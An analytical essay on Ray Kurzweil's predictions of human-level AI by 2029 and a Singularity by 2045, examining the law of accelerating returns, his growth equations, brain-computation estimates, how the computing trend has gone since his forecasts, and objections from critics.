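# Ray Kurzweil's case that superintelligence will arrive soon and be safe

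## What does Kurzweil predict for 2029 and 2045?

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and author who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s. He developed reading machines for the blind, music synthesisers and speech recognition software, and started companies to sell them. He is now "principal researcher and AI visionary" at Google, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. Outside engineering, he is best known for predicting that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that a "Singularity" will come in about 2045, when people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence many times over. Kurzweil looks forward to both events, though many people who accept similar dates expect a catastrophe.

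Kurzweil first used forecasting as a business tool. In *The Power of Ideas* (2005), he recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, and only rarely because engineers cannot make them work. Products take years to develop, so he began modeling how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, and designing for the components that would be available at launch. In the 1980s he extended the same models to 2010, 2020 and beyond. His forecasts about machine intelligence grew out of this work. They rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for building the next.

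Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the intellectual work humans can do, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Superintelligence is an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Takeoff is the move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Kurzweil acknowledges such risks in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He predicts that life on earth will change profoundly for the better by 2045 if people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges on the way. If they fail, he says, human survival is in question.

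### 2029: from passing as human to surpassing humans

Kurzweil at first used the Turing test to define human-level intelligence. In this test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, judges hold text conversations with a machine and some people they cannot see. The machine passes if the judges cannot tell which one it is. Turing left the rules vague, so a lenient examiner could pass a machine decades before a strict one would.

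Kurzweil built his earliest forecast around that vagueness. *Passing the Turing Test*, which he wrote for his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), argues that computers will not pass the test on a single day and divides the achievement into four levels. At level 1, programs match people in narrow areas such as chess or the diagnosis of particular illnesses, and he thought computers were already there. At level 2, which he expected around the end of the century, people rely on such programs for a wide variety of tasks. At level 3, a single system arguably passes the full test, but experts disagree about the method. He expected the first reports of this between 2000 and 2010, followed by several decades of controversy. At level 4, which he dated "sometime between 2020 and 2070", no reasonable person who knows the field doubts that computers can pass.

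Kurzweil gave no assurance that his range of 2020 to 2070 would prove more accurate than Turing's forecast. Turing had expected success by 2000, fifty years after his paper. A pass within Kurzweil's range would come 70 to 120 years after the paper, or 1.4 to 2.4 times as long as Turing expected, which Kurzweil thought a respectable error for so long a forecast. By 2005 he remembered his own range as narrower than it was. In *The Power of Ideas* he describes the 1990 book as ending with machines that become indistinguishable from people within the first half of the twenty-first century, which moves the end of the range from 2070 to 2050.

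Kurzweil named a single year in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where he forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He repeated the forecast in 2005 and has kept to it since, though his idea of what the milestone involves has broadened.

In *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that nonbiological intelligence would match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within a quarter of a century, with both the hardware and the software ready by the end of the 2020s. He expected machines to then far surpass people, partly because they can share knowledge instantly.

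Kurzweil later made the test harder. He has a bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much more difficult than other versions of the test. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview recorded when 2029 was "six, seven years from now", he asked for a conversation of several hours and a judge with a sophisticated grasp of what computers can and cannot do, because he thought even an average engineer might not probe deeply enough. He expected a large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text, to pass the test, but only one that handled chains of reasoning better than the models available then. He complained that one of those models could count the legs on ten elephants and then fail to understand the same question about eleven.

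By 2024 Kurzweil had raised the milestone above human level. He reasons that a machine able to pass the Turing test would have to hide much of its ability, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. He concludes that AI systems able to pass will go "far beyond the best humans in most fields". The argument works if machine abilities develop unevenly. A long and searching test finds the weakest skill, so a machine passes only when that skill reaches human level, and by then its other skills will have had years to surpass it. Kurzweil's conclusion is still an inference, because passing would show only that the machine can imitate an ordinary person, who is not an expert in most fields.

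In the Science Friday radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (June 2024), Kurzweil said his 1999 forecast covered the Turing test "and also AGI", meaning a computer that can do basically anything a human can. His book, published the same month, gives the 1999 forecast as the Turing test alone. The 2029 date therefore covers at least three different things: a machine that passes for human in conversation, one that can do whatever a human can, and one that outperforms the best humans in most fields. These could easily arrive years apart, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose among them.

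Other people's estimates have moved closer to Kurzweil's. On the podcast, he said that experts at a Stanford conference held in response to his 1999 forecast gave an average answer of a hundred years, and that a fifth of them answered never. He also cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts predicted human-level machine intelligence by around 2060. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the consensus was between the 2040s and the 2050s when he was writing early drafts of his 2024 book. By May 2022 it matched his date of 2029, and it later dipped as low as 2026, which he noted put him in the slow camp. He told Science Friday that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he saw no reason to change his forecast.

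### What "singularity" has meant

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, such as when dividing by zero. In physics, it is the infinitely dense point at the centre of a black hole. Several people before Kurzweil applied the word or the idea behind it to the future of technology, but they meant different things by it.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil traces the idea of a singularity to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that accelerating technology seemed to be carrying humanity towards "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Von Neumann's remark was about the pace of technology in general and did not mention thinking machines.

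The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity in the 1960s, though he did not use that word. He reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called this process an intelligence explosion, and once started it would need no human involvement. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, used "singularity" for the coming upheaval in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) and then in a paper for a NASA-organised symposium in 1993. Vinge thought it would begin when "entities with greater than human intelligence" appeared, after which events would accelerate beyond human control. His phrase could refer to machines or altered people.

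Kurzweil's version borrows from all of them. His definition in the 2001 essay, technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history, is close to von Neumann's. His illustration, which is close to Good's, imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's scientists and thinking a thousand times faster, because their brains are mostly nonbiological. In a year, they would do a millennium's worth of work. One of the first things they would invent is a way to become even more intelligent, and once they think a million times faster, they would make about a century of progress in an hour.

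In Good's account, machines do the inventing while people watch, whereas Kurzweil expects it to be done by scientists who have rebuilt their own minds. People, of a sort, therefore remain part of the process that takes progress beyond ordinary human reach. He adds in the same essay that the intelligence that emerges will continue to represent human civilisation, because that civilisation is already a joint product of humans and machines. Much of his later confidence depends on people being part of the process, and someone who starts from Good's picture has no reason to share it.

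He also thinks the singularity is less of a barrier than the metaphor suggests. He argues that growth rates will stay finite and that the curve looks vertical only to a present-day, unenhanced person. In 2005, he answered the claim that nobody can know what lies beyond the singularity by noting that physicists draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. By 2024, his answer relied on enhancement. He says the word "singularity" captures the inability of present minds to comprehend the shift, but he expects people to improve their own cognition quickly enough to adapt as it happens.

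### 2045: an event that happens to people

Between 2005 and 2024, Kurzweil kept the date of the Singularity at 2045 but changed his description of the event. In the 2005 question-and-answer text, he describes tiny robots in the body and brain, greatly enhanced human intelligence and an intimate merger between people and their technology, but says "that's just the precursor" to the Singularity. The Singularity itself, he says, comes when nonbiological intelligence with access to its own design improves itself in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress.

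In the 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with computers by adding layers of virtual neurons in the cloud (computers reached over a network) to their biological brains, gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he writes. He similarly told Science Friday that 2045 "basically means" that a person will be able to shift awareness between the brain and the cloud, and that it will feel like thinking does now. The 2024 book still includes self-improving AI, but as one of the developments of the 2030s.

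The two definitions can give different answers about whether the Singularity has arrived. If superintelligent machines were redesigning themselves every month in 2045 while human brains remained as they are, progress would be too fast for unenhanced people to follow. That would meet the 2005 definition but not the 2024 one, because nobody would have merged with the machines. Even in 2005, though, Kurzweil called the Singularity a transformation in human capability. His critics fear roughly this scenario, in which machines advance and people do not.

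Kurzweil's figures for the size of the change have also shifted. The figure of a billion applies to machines in the 2005 text, but to people in a statement in AI Business' *Ray Kurzweil Predicts That the Singularity Will Take Place by 2045*, where he says they will multiply their "effective intelligence" by merging with what they have made. More recent figures are in the millions. The thousandfold figure in the 2024 book applies to the 2030s and the first links between brain and cloud.

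| Source | What he compares | Factor | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Nonbiological intelligence created in that year, against all human intelligence in 2005 | A billion | 2045 |
| AI Business | People's effective intelligence after merging, against before | A billion | 2045 |
| Lex Fridman Podcast | "Our intelligence", against today's | Many millions | By 2045 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | The nonbiological parts of a person's mind, against the biological parts | Thousands | When the cloud link arrives, in the 2030s |
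| Kurzweil, 2024 | The extended mind, against the unextended one | Many millions | By 2045 |
| PC Gamer | Human intelligence, against today's | A million | By 2045 |

The figures in the 2024 book are consistent with each other. At one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil gave Science Friday for the cloud, capacity grows about a thousandfold in ten years, so a mind that is thousands of times larger in the mid-2030s would be millions of times larger in the mid-2040s. His older prediction, that machine intelligence in 2045 would be a billion times all human intelligence, is less consistent with these figures. Divided equally among people, it would come to roughly a billion times each person's intelligence, which is a hundred to a thousand times more than the newer figures. At one doubling a year, that difference equals seven to ten years of growth, yet the predicted date is still 2045.

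The research group AI Impacts raises a related objection in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. If the Singularity is a particular event, the group cannot see why it should happen when hardware is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. The number might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive must already have happened. It is also unclear why the events Kurzweil predicts for the mid-2040s would cause a profound transformation if those he predicts for the early 2030s would not. The objection is a good one, and the change of multiplier strengthens it, because if a billion and "many millions" can both mark 2045, neither is a threshold that something has to cross. Kurzweil himself also insists that the curve has no break in it. It therefore seems best to read 2045 as a label for a period of very steep growth. The contents pages of *The Singularity Is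 Near* (2005) suggest that the label came from estimates of computing capacity, since they list "Setting a Date for the Singularity" under the chapter on that subject. The multipliers are all amounts of computation as well, and Kurzweil further assumes that a mind with a million times the capacity is a million times as intelligent.

### The order of events

Kurzweil places these dates in a history of the universe divided into six "epochs", each of which creates the next: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. In his 2024 account, humanity is in the fourth epoch, and a machine that passes the Turing test will begin the fifth. The merger therefore starts in 2029 and culminates in 2045.

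Kurzweil told Science Friday that medical progress now gives people back about four months of life expectancy for each year they live, a net loss of eight months. He expects it to give back a full year sometime between 2029 and 2035, a point he calls longevity escape velocity. After that, the passage of time would no longer shorten a person's life expectancy. He does not call this immortality, since a twenty-year-old with decades of life expectancy can still die in an accident tomorrow.

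Kurzweil expects brains to be linked to computers in the 2030s. The link would connect to the upper levels of the neocortex, where he says we do our thinking. On the podcast he compared it to a smartphone that a person no longer has to find, switch on and type into. Neuralink makes brain-computer interfaces, which are devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both. Kurzweil said its implants do not carry enough information for the link he predicts, and he looks to nanobots, hypothetical robots no bigger than a blood cell, to do better. He expects the added capacity to then grow with the cloud until 2045.

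Kurzweil has changed his predictions for the intermediate steps more than those for 2029 and 2045. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, by which time medicine would be able to overcome most major diseases, and nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s. In his 2024 book, nanotechnology is still maturing during the 2030s. The merger predicted for 2045 depends on nanotechnology, so there is now about a decade less to prepare for it.

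Kurzweil gives superintelligence no headline year of its own. The publisher's jacket text for *The Singularity is Nearer* puts it in the 2030s, well before the Singularity. His own remark about machines that outdo the best humans in most fields implies something close to it by 2029. Either way, the takeoff is much shorter than the sixteen years between his two dates, and machines pull ahead before people have any link that would let them follow. On the podcast, Lex Fridman asked him for the probability that people will merge with AI rather than be replaced by it. Kurzweil gave no number, but replied that most technology increases human abilities. Fridman later asked whether automation would this time destroy jobs for good, unlike in the twentieth century. Kurzweil answered that it depends on how quickly people can merge with this type of intelligence. If language models overcome their key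 problems while human intelligence remains unenhanced, he said, "that might be a negative scenario". He believes the enhancement will come, because enhancing ourselves is the reason we create technologies.

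## How does the law of accelerating returns produce those dates?

Kurzweil gets both dates from one chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 of computing equipment, adjusted for inflation, could perform in each year since 1900. He extends the curve and reads off the years in which it reaches the capacity of one human brain, and then of all human brains together. He also assumes that the software to turn this capacity into intelligence will be ready at about the same time. The law of accelerating returns is his reason for expecting the curve to continue. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he takes it to prove that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

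### Feedback and S-curves

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil applies the law to evolution in general and treats technology as a continuation of biology. Each stage starts with better tools, so it takes less time. The first steps of life took billions of years, the major shifts of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Engineers now use each generation of computers to design the next. Spending creates a second feedback loop. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which speeds up growth further.

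Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves forever. He describes each one's progress as an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens, and flattens as the technology nears its limits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes one such curve. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019, when the features on chips would be only a few atoms wide. But chips were already the fifth computing technology on his chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one technology neared its limits, another replaced it, and overall performance kept growing. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to be the sixth.

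Kurzweil argues that the resources that matter for technological growth are human ingenuity and the tools left by earlier stages, which improve with every stage. This is his answer to the standard objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as rabbits in Australia ran out of food and space.

Kurzweil's evidence in the essay is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* lists the magazine articles and online chronologies he used for the 2005 version. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil's points curved upwards because the time computing power per dollar took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time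 he was writing.

### The equations

Kurzweil supports the law with a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The simplest version makes two assumptions:

V = C₁W

W = C₂ ∫ V dt

The model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t), where W is knowledge and W₀ is its starting value. Money in a savings account follows the same equation. The more there is, the faster it grows, and the time it takes to double stays the same.

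In Kurzweil's data, however, the doubling time was shrinking. He therefore adds N, the amount people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate n. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V. If k stands for all the constants multiplied together, the equation becomes:

dW/dt = k·e^(nt)·W

The essay gets the solution wrong. Kurzweil gives computing power the form V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and calls it a double exponential, meaning a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. But raising a power to a further power multiplies the two exponents, so his expression is the same as Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). The exponent contains t squared, and the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, in a straight line. The correct solution is:

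W = W₀·exp((k/n)(e^(nt) − 1))

This one is a double exponential because its growth rate, k·e^(nt), doubles at regular intervals. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, starts from the same equation and correctly derives a double exponential, so the mistake appears only in the essay.

In the appendix, Kurzweil also considers faster growth. If knowledge (W) grew in proportion to its own square, dW/dt = W², it would become infinite at a definite date, which would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. He rejects this because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because he thinks a double exponential fits the data. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* finds that storage, bandwidth and calculation speed have all improved faster than exponentially over long periods. It compares several explanations,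 only some of which reach infinity at a definite date, but concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish between them.

For his forecasts Kurzweil uses a formula fitted to the twentieth-century data, in which S is cps per $1,000:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 2000, for example, the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion, calculations per second. The formula gives these values for other years:

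| Year | cps per $1,000 | Time to double at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The model and the formula have the same general shape, but their numbers do not match. In the model, the growth rate of computing rises exactly as fast as spending does. In the formula, the growth rate rises by only 1.2% a year and takes 57 years to double, so spending should also have grown by about 1.2% a year. But Kurzweil's spending figures, as AI Impacts reconstructs them, rise from $100 billion a year in 2005 to $1 trillion by 2030, which is close to 10% a year. Under the model, that spending would have raised the growth rate of computing tenfold over those 25 years. The formula is therefore a fit to past data, and the model gives little independent reason to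 trust its extension into the future.

### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

To turn calculations into dates, Kurzweil needs to know how many the brain performs. His estimate in the 2001 essay multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps). By his formula, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2023, and one cent buys it in about 2037. He counts the human race as ten billion brains, or 2 × 10²⁶ cps, which $1,000 buys in about 2049.

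The estimate depends on how much of the brain's detail a machine must reproduce. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ cps for a machine that does what each region of the brain does without imitating every cell, and 10¹⁹, a thousand times more, for one that simulates all the important details of every neuron and connection. He has some evidence that the less detailed approach can work. The engineer Lloyd Watts built a program that locates and identifies sounds much as the human auditory system does, and the essay reports that such models need about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons could theoretically perform. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) compares several estimates of the brain's capacity, including 10¹⁴ from the roboticist Hans Moravec.

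With hardware at human level by 2023, the 2029 date leaves six years for the software to catch up. The 2045 date comes from a calculation about the whole world's computing, which AI Impacts sets out from *The Singularity Is Near*. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps. The world will be spending at least $1 trillion a year on computation, a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add 10³⁵ cps. All living human brains together manage about 10²⁶ cps. The machines built in a single year would then have a billion times the capacity of the human race, which Kurzweil judges enough to count as a Singularity.

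The fitted formula does not reach 10²⁶ cps until late 2048, so the calculation is three or four years early even on Kurzweil's own curve. AI Impacts also points out that the calculation compares one year's production of computers with all existing brains, though this changes little if computers last only a few years.

Kurzweil has a good answer to people who doubt his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that tiny tubules inside neurons perform quantum computation, which would make the brain far more powerful than a count of its connections implies. Kurzweil replied in the essay that if the tubules made each neuron a thousand times more complex, machines would reach the brain's capacity only nine years later. A millionfold error would delay them by 17 years, and a billionfold error by 24. The delays are this short because exponential growth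 multiplies computing power quickly, and double exponential growth does so even faster.

The law of accelerating returns produces Kurzweil's dates only if growth continues at the rate he forecasts. The table compares his figures with the delays that two slower, constant rates would produce.

| Brain capacity underestimated by a factor of | Delay on Kurzweil's 2001 model | Delay if computing doubles every 16 months | Delay if computing doubles every 2.5 years |
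|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 9 years | 13 years | 25 years |
| A million | 17 years | 27 years | 50 years |
| A billion | 24 years | 40 years | 75 years |

His dates can therefore survive a very bad estimate of the brain but not a moderate error in the growth rate.

### What the curve has done since

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil gives a doubling time of sixteen months for the computing power a dollar buys. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as when the 2005 book came out. His formula implies a factor of about 220,000 over the same period, so growth fell short by a factor of about twenty.

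The growth rate has also largely stopped rising. Kurzweil gives an increase of 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, or one doubling every 18 months. According to the formula, the doubling time should have fallen from 21 months to 12 over that period, but the average for those 47 years is close to the rate since 2005. His 2024 chart, which begins in 1939, shows a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth at a roughly constant rate.

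*The Progress of Computing*, a 2001 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, suggests where the upward bend in the older chart came from. Nordhaus found that performance improved perhaps tenfold in the whole century before the Second World War. After a sharp break, it grew by about 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 19 months. By Kurzweil's formula, computing improved about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 alone. If Nordhaus is right, the history consists of a slow period and a fast one. A smooth curve fitted through both will bend upwards, making long-run growth look faster than exponential, and will keep bending after the data end. Kurzweil disagrees about the early period, and notes beside his 2024 chart that estimates for older electromechanical devices extend the trend back to the 1880s.

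Computing power per dollar is below the level Kurzweil forecast, as well as growing more slowly. *Halfway to the Singularity* uses Kurzweil's own data to show that his forecast for 2023, 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, was about a hundred times too high. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an essay sympathetic to Kurzweil, lists chips at between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, which is a similar gap.

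Some of this gap could come from the choice of unit. Kurzweil says in the 2001 essay that his figures from 2000 onwards count the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones, and this difference matches the size of the shortfall. The forecast for 2023 looks about right if recent chips are measured by these simpler calculations, but it is badly wrong if they are measured by ordinary arithmetic. The choice of unit can't explain why the forecast of growth since 2005 was wrong, because the 2024 chart uses one unit throughout.

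Other measurements show slower progress than Kurzweil's. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper, up from about four years over the previous quarter-century. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Kurzweil's chart follows the best machine of any kind, so it counts a switch to a cheaper type of chip as progress, while a study of graphics chips alone leaves such switches out. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth* argues that measurements over short periods are a poor guide for a similar reason, and adds a recent graphics chip to Kurzweil's old plot to show that it lies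 close to the trend. This is a fair defence of the long-run trend, but the plot spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, so a chip that appears close to the line can still miss the forecast by a factor of a hundred.

At the rate Kurzweil reports, the original calculation no longer gives 2045. If $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ cps in 2023 and the figure doubles every 16 months, it will reach about 10¹⁹ in 2045. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, that is the most one could hope for, and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ is more likely. The 10²⁶ cps that defined the Singularity in 2005 would not arrive until about 2076.

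Kurzweil has been able to keep the dates because he has changed other numbers in the calculation. His 2024 book estimates the brain at 10¹⁴ cps, a hundredth of the 2005 figure, and $1,000 of hardware did reach that level in about 2023. His newer target for 2045 is a mind extended about a millionfold, or 10²⁰ cps, which $1,000 would buy in about 2050 at the slower rate. The new figures are defensible on their own, and 10¹⁴ was already among the estimates that Bostrom compared in 1997. But with the old targets, the slower growth would have delayed the dates by a decade or more.

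### Limits and diminishing returns

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis rejects the idea that a chain of S-curves can keep producing exponential growth. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argues that growth in nature follows S-curves, and that what looks like an exponential is the early part of one. A succession of small S-curves can form a larger S-curve, which also flattens. On this view, Kurzweil is right that new technologies replace old ones but wrong to expect overall growth to keep accelerating.

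Kurzweil agrees that computing power has a limit. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, he puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ cps. He and Modis therefore disagree about where the curve bends, and nobody can tell from past data who is right, because the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential. The physical limit is too distant to affect the 2045 date, but the difficulty of moving from one technology to the next could slow progress this century. Kurzweil's evidence that a replacement will turn up consists of four earlier changes. The fifth is overdue by his own schedule. In 2001 he expected three-dimensional computing to take over during the 2010s, but the 2024 book still places the successors to transistors in the future.

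In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that improvements to an intelligent system might bring diminishing returns, so that even an endless series of them would add up to a modest total. A similar worry applies to Kurzweil's simple model, which assumes that doubling the world's knowledge, W, doubles how fast it grows. If discoveries instead get harder as the easy ones run out, growth could follow dW/dt = k·W^a, with a less than 1. When a is one half, knowledge eventually grows with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The 2005 appendix covers cases where a is 1 or greater, but not cases where it is less than 1.

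Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative because, he argues, innovations multiply each other's effects, so a better circuit combined with a better algorithm gives more than the sum of the two. Innovations do combine this way, but that does not show that the next one will be as easy to find.

Diminishing returns are also compatible with the growth Kurzweil has recorded. If discoveries get harder while spending grows exponentially at rate n, progress settles into ordinary exponential growth at rate n/(1 − a). On a logarithmic chart this is a straight line, like the one in the 2024 book. The same line could come from self-sustaining feedback or from rising budgets that offset the growing difficulty of discoveries. In the second case, growth would slow once budgets stopped rising. Kurzweil's price-performance chart can't distinguish between these explanations because it leaves out how much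 people spent to achieve each gain.

### From hardware to intelligence

A computer with the capacity of a brain still needs a program. Kurzweil grants this in the 2001 essay, calling hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. Walsh gives the example of a dog with a sped-up brain, which would think faster but still would not play chess.

Kurzweil's main plan in 2001 was to copy the program from the brain. Researchers would begin by cutting frozen brains into thin slices and scanning them one layer at a time. Scanners outside the skull would improve until they could show individual connections. By about 2030, billions of nanobots would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record every relevant feature from close up. Engineers would work out what each region does, write programs that do the same, and run them on circuits that were already ten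 million times faster than neurons.

In 2005 he argued that this understanding would arrive on time because it was growing exponentially too. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and so was the size of the databases that held the results. AI Impacts observes that he never converts this into a date. He says software is developing "fast" but does not measure how far it has to go, so he has not shown that it will be ready when the hardware is. Understanding of the brain also may not grow as fast as the data about it.

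Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this their central objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software, which can come only from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, some means of duplicating brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect enough understanding by 2045 without a massive acceleration of science, and argued that science was more likely to run into what they called a complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their explanation that closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons, so the brain's structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more.

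Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain cannot be as complicated as his critics feared, because the instructions for building it have to fit into the genome. He had made a version of this argument in his 2001 essay, where he estimated that the human genome holds about a billion bytes, or about 100 million once the repetition is removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He inferred that much of the brain must consist of a few designs repeated many times. He also denied that software improves slowly. He noted that computers solved one planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

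The genome argument shows that there is a limit to how much design the brain can contain, and it is a strong reply to the idea that every circuit is unique. It is weaker evidence of how hard the design is to work out. A genome builds a brain only with the help of cells, a body and years of experience, and Kurzweil says that contact with the world makes the brain more than ten million times more complex than its initial design. The planning problem is a single, well-defined task, and people already knew what a correct answer looked like.

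Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning makes it possible to simulate systems that nobody understands. A sufficiently accurate copy of a brain would work even if its makers couldn't explain it. This second of the three routes avoids the difficulty of understanding the brain but introduces another, because the copy has to include every detail that matters and its makers may not know which details those are.

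Progress since 2011 has mostly come by the third route. Engineers build large artificial neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, and train them on examples until they perform well. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls Frank Rosenblatt telling him in 1964 that networks with many layers might overcome the failings of single-layer ones. He says computers were then far too weak to test the idea properly, and researchers largely neglected it until the mid-2010s, when hardware became cheap enough to train networks of a hundred layers.

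This history supports Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware more than Allen and Greaves's emphasis on understanding, because cheap computation made an old idea work before researchers understood the brain. But the history does not support the route he expected to be most productive, and it weakens the link between his estimate of the brain's computing power and his dates. That estimate is for running a mind. A neural network also has to learn, which takes far more computation than answering a question afterwards, and the estimate does not indicate how much learning is enough. Matching the brain's calculations per second is therefore a rough sign that human-level AI may be within reach, but it gives no reason to prefer 2029 to a date ten years earlier or later.

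### From computing to progress in general

Kurzweil extends the law beyond computers. In the 2001 essay he claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He repeated the doubling claim in his talk *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), predicting that the next 90 years would bring as much change as the previous 10,000.

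The figure of 20,000 years is slightly high. It credits each decade with the rate reached at its end, counting the first ten years at twice the present rate, the next ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is just under 15,000 years. The larger problem is that a "year of progress" has no unit. Calculations per second can be counted, but there is no agreed way to add up the wheel, antibiotics and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil relies on the shrinking intervals between major events, and the result depends on which events he picks. Recent inventions are easier to remember and to tell apart, so the events on a list drawn up today will tend to cluster near the present.

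A common complaint, which *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* repeats, is that Kurzweil picks technologies that fit the law and ignores those that don't. His examples outside computing include the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell by about 99.997% between his 2005 and 2024 books, a larger improvement than he reports for computing. But airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1970s. The law works best for technologies that store, move or read information, and Kurzweil says in the essay that it can be measured precisely for these technologies.

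A broader test is Kurzweil's 2001 prediction that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. He gave the official speed limit for growth at the time as 3.5% a year, so growth should have reached 14% by 2020. No large advanced economy has sustained anything close to that. Computing power per dollar rose many thousands of times over those years, so most of the gain in computing did not carry over into economic output.

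In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to Kurzweil's reading of his curves by pointing out that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. An observer at any point sees a gentle slope behind and a steep climb ahead, so the explosion always seems about to begin. Kurzweil himself thought in 2001 that productivity was just entering its "explosive phase", and in 2024 he wrote that the curve had begun to steepen sharply in the early 2020s. He can answer that he takes his dates from quantities such as 10¹⁶ cps, which the curve reaches in a particular year whatever its shape. That answer works only for things that can be counted, so it covers computing but not progress as a whole.

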